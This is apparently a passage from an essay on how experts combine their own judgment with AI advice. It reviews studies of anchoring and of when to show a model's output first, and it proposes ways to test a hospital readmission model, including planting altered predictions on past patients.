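Radiologists may also neglect information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, reports that, without AI, clinical history helped most in the cases where it had most to add. When radiologists saw AI predictions, this pattern reversed. Some loss of benefit is reasonable, because history matters less once the reading of the image is more precise, but the loss was about 2.6 times what this justifies. In the readmission study, a clinician might stop mentioning that a patient lives alone once the model's eight features are on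 the screen. This is one more reason to collect a list of relevant facts that the model lacks before revealing anything.

### A first or a second opinion

The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear overall difference between physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first and those who wrote their own first. It was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of writing first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing GPT-4's analysis first.

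The trial's baseline, the 75% that physicians scored without AI, comes from the first answers that the second-opinion physicians gave before they saw the AI's analysis, not from a separate group. Some of their 7-point gain may therefore come from looking at the case again. These first answers are also the trial's most useful record of what the AI changed. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or 8%. Nobody can make the same count for physicians who saw the AI first, because there is no record of how they would have answered alone.

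The comparison between the two orders has another flaw, because physicians who went first influenced both the diagnoses and the next steps in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. The AI's analysis included all of the physician's next steps in 52% of the sampled cases when the physician had gone first, against 24% when the AI had. Physicians who went first often got their own ideas back, which may explain part of their lower score. The sample covered only two of the six written cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

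### Planting altered outputs

The developers can distinguish learning from anchoring by deliberately altering some of the model's outputs, as in the earlier test with two swapped features.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, who read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Two groups received AI recommendations, six sound and six with a planted error. One group answered before seeing each recommendation and could then revise, and the other saw the recommendation first. A third group worked without AI.

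| Share of answers | Answered first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Correct, with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Answering first protected trainees considerably against bad advice, and they did about as well as those who had no AI. It did not clearly hurt their performance when the advice was good, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Because the first answers were locked, Yan could also count the changes in each direction. Trainees abandoned a correct answer in 10.3% of cases with misleading advice and corrected a wrong one in 19.5% of cases with sound advice. "Correct" here means matching the answer that a panel of seven experts preferred, and the right answer is less clear-cut in real classrooms.

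This is a much larger benefit than breast radiologists got. They followed altered recommendations nearly as often when they had read the mammogram first as when they had not. Trainee teachers and radiologists differ in too many ways to tell why the benefit was larger for one group.

For the readmission study, the developers could raise or lower the model's predicted risk by 20 points for a few past patients and compare the weight of advice in the two kinds of case. These figures are invented:

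| | Weight on actual predictions | Weight on altered predictions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 0.6 | 0.1 | Checks the prediction against the patient |
| Clinician B | 0.6 | 0.6 | Follows whatever is on the screen |
| Clinician C | 0.1 | 0.1 | Keeps the first answer regardless |

Clinician B may be acting rationally, since someone who knows that the model is accurate and sees nothing odd about a prediction has good reason to follow it. But B's agreement doesn't count in the model's favour, because B would have agreed just as readily with a different output.

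The test works only if the clinicians can detect the alteration. If the record gives no hint that 35% is more plausible than 55%, even an excellent clinician will follow the altered figure. The developers should therefore choose patients whose records clearly conflict with the altered figure. They should alter only a few outputs, because clinicians who notice several errors will start to distrust everything. They should also use past patients, so that nobody receives worse care. Warning the clinicians would make them unusually suspicious, so the consent form can say that the developers will explain some details of the study afterwards.

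### Defending a first answer

Clinician C shows the opposite fault. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice, as the veterinary radiologists perhaps did when they revised so few of their provisional findings.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people mostly kept their own answer when an AI disagreed with them. The ten datasets covered more than 41,000 decisions, from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they were right, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

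The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements. By the paper's averages, people ended up with the right answer in about 52% of them, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

Similarly, shoppers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues who had already read customer reviews often didn't revise their opinion at all after seeing the AI's summary. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students adopted an AI's conflicting answer 82% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 36% of the time when they had the most. Adopting the AI's answer less often when confident is sensible only if the students were more often right when they were confident.

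Keeping a record of every change may make the problem worse. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers accepted roughly 14% fewer AI recommendations when an HR evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. The readmission developers should therefore keep names out of the revision files and tell clinicians that no manager will read the files. Asking clinicians for a reason whether they keep or change a rating also avoids making revision the option that takes more work.

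Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides between them, so the first person is not asked to reconsider. This required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In all ten datasets, it did better than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person agreed with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time. By the same averages, these decisions were right in about 62% of the disagreements, no better than always siding with the AI. Most of the gain therefore came from overcoming the first person's reluctance to change their answer.

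The readmission developers can borrow the idea. If a clinician and the model disagree about length of stay, another clinician who has seen neither answer can rate it.

### When to show the output first

Sometimes experts judge better after seeing the model's output, and asking for their expectation first wastes their time or makes the answer worse. For example, a doctor who has to decide today whether a patient can go home needs the most accurate estimate available, whether or not it is independent of the model. If the doctor's error is 10 points, the model's is 5, and the errors are independent, the best combination has an error of 4.5 points, compared with 10 if the prediction is withheld. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study made better decisions about diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI first. The argument for showing the prediction first is weaker if the AI is often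 wrong, as the results for Yan's trainees show, or if doctors combine evidence as badly as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did.

Showing the output first makes more sense when the expert can check it. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from a law-school entrance test, with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw its written reasoning got 72.5% right, more than the AI itself, while students who saw only its answer got 48.5%. The first group also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for the second. A reader can check each step of the written reasoning against the question. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, explanations did not clearly help, perhaps because shapes are hard to describe in words.

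Experts can answer some questions only after seeing the model's output, such as whether a heatmap is readable or where a written rationale goes wrong.

A model may also have found something that no expert would think of. If blinded clinicians don't mention day of discharge, their omission shows that it is unexpected but doesn't help explain it. Clinicians who have seen the ranking can suggest mechanisms, such as the nurses' rota or the clerk's coding of planned scans. The developers can then test these hypotheses on new data or in a trial.

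A hospital that routinely shows the prediction first can still withhold it for a random tenth of past patients and ask clinicians for their own estimates. It would then know how well its clinicians judge unaided and how much the model changes their estimates, without delaying decisions about current patients.
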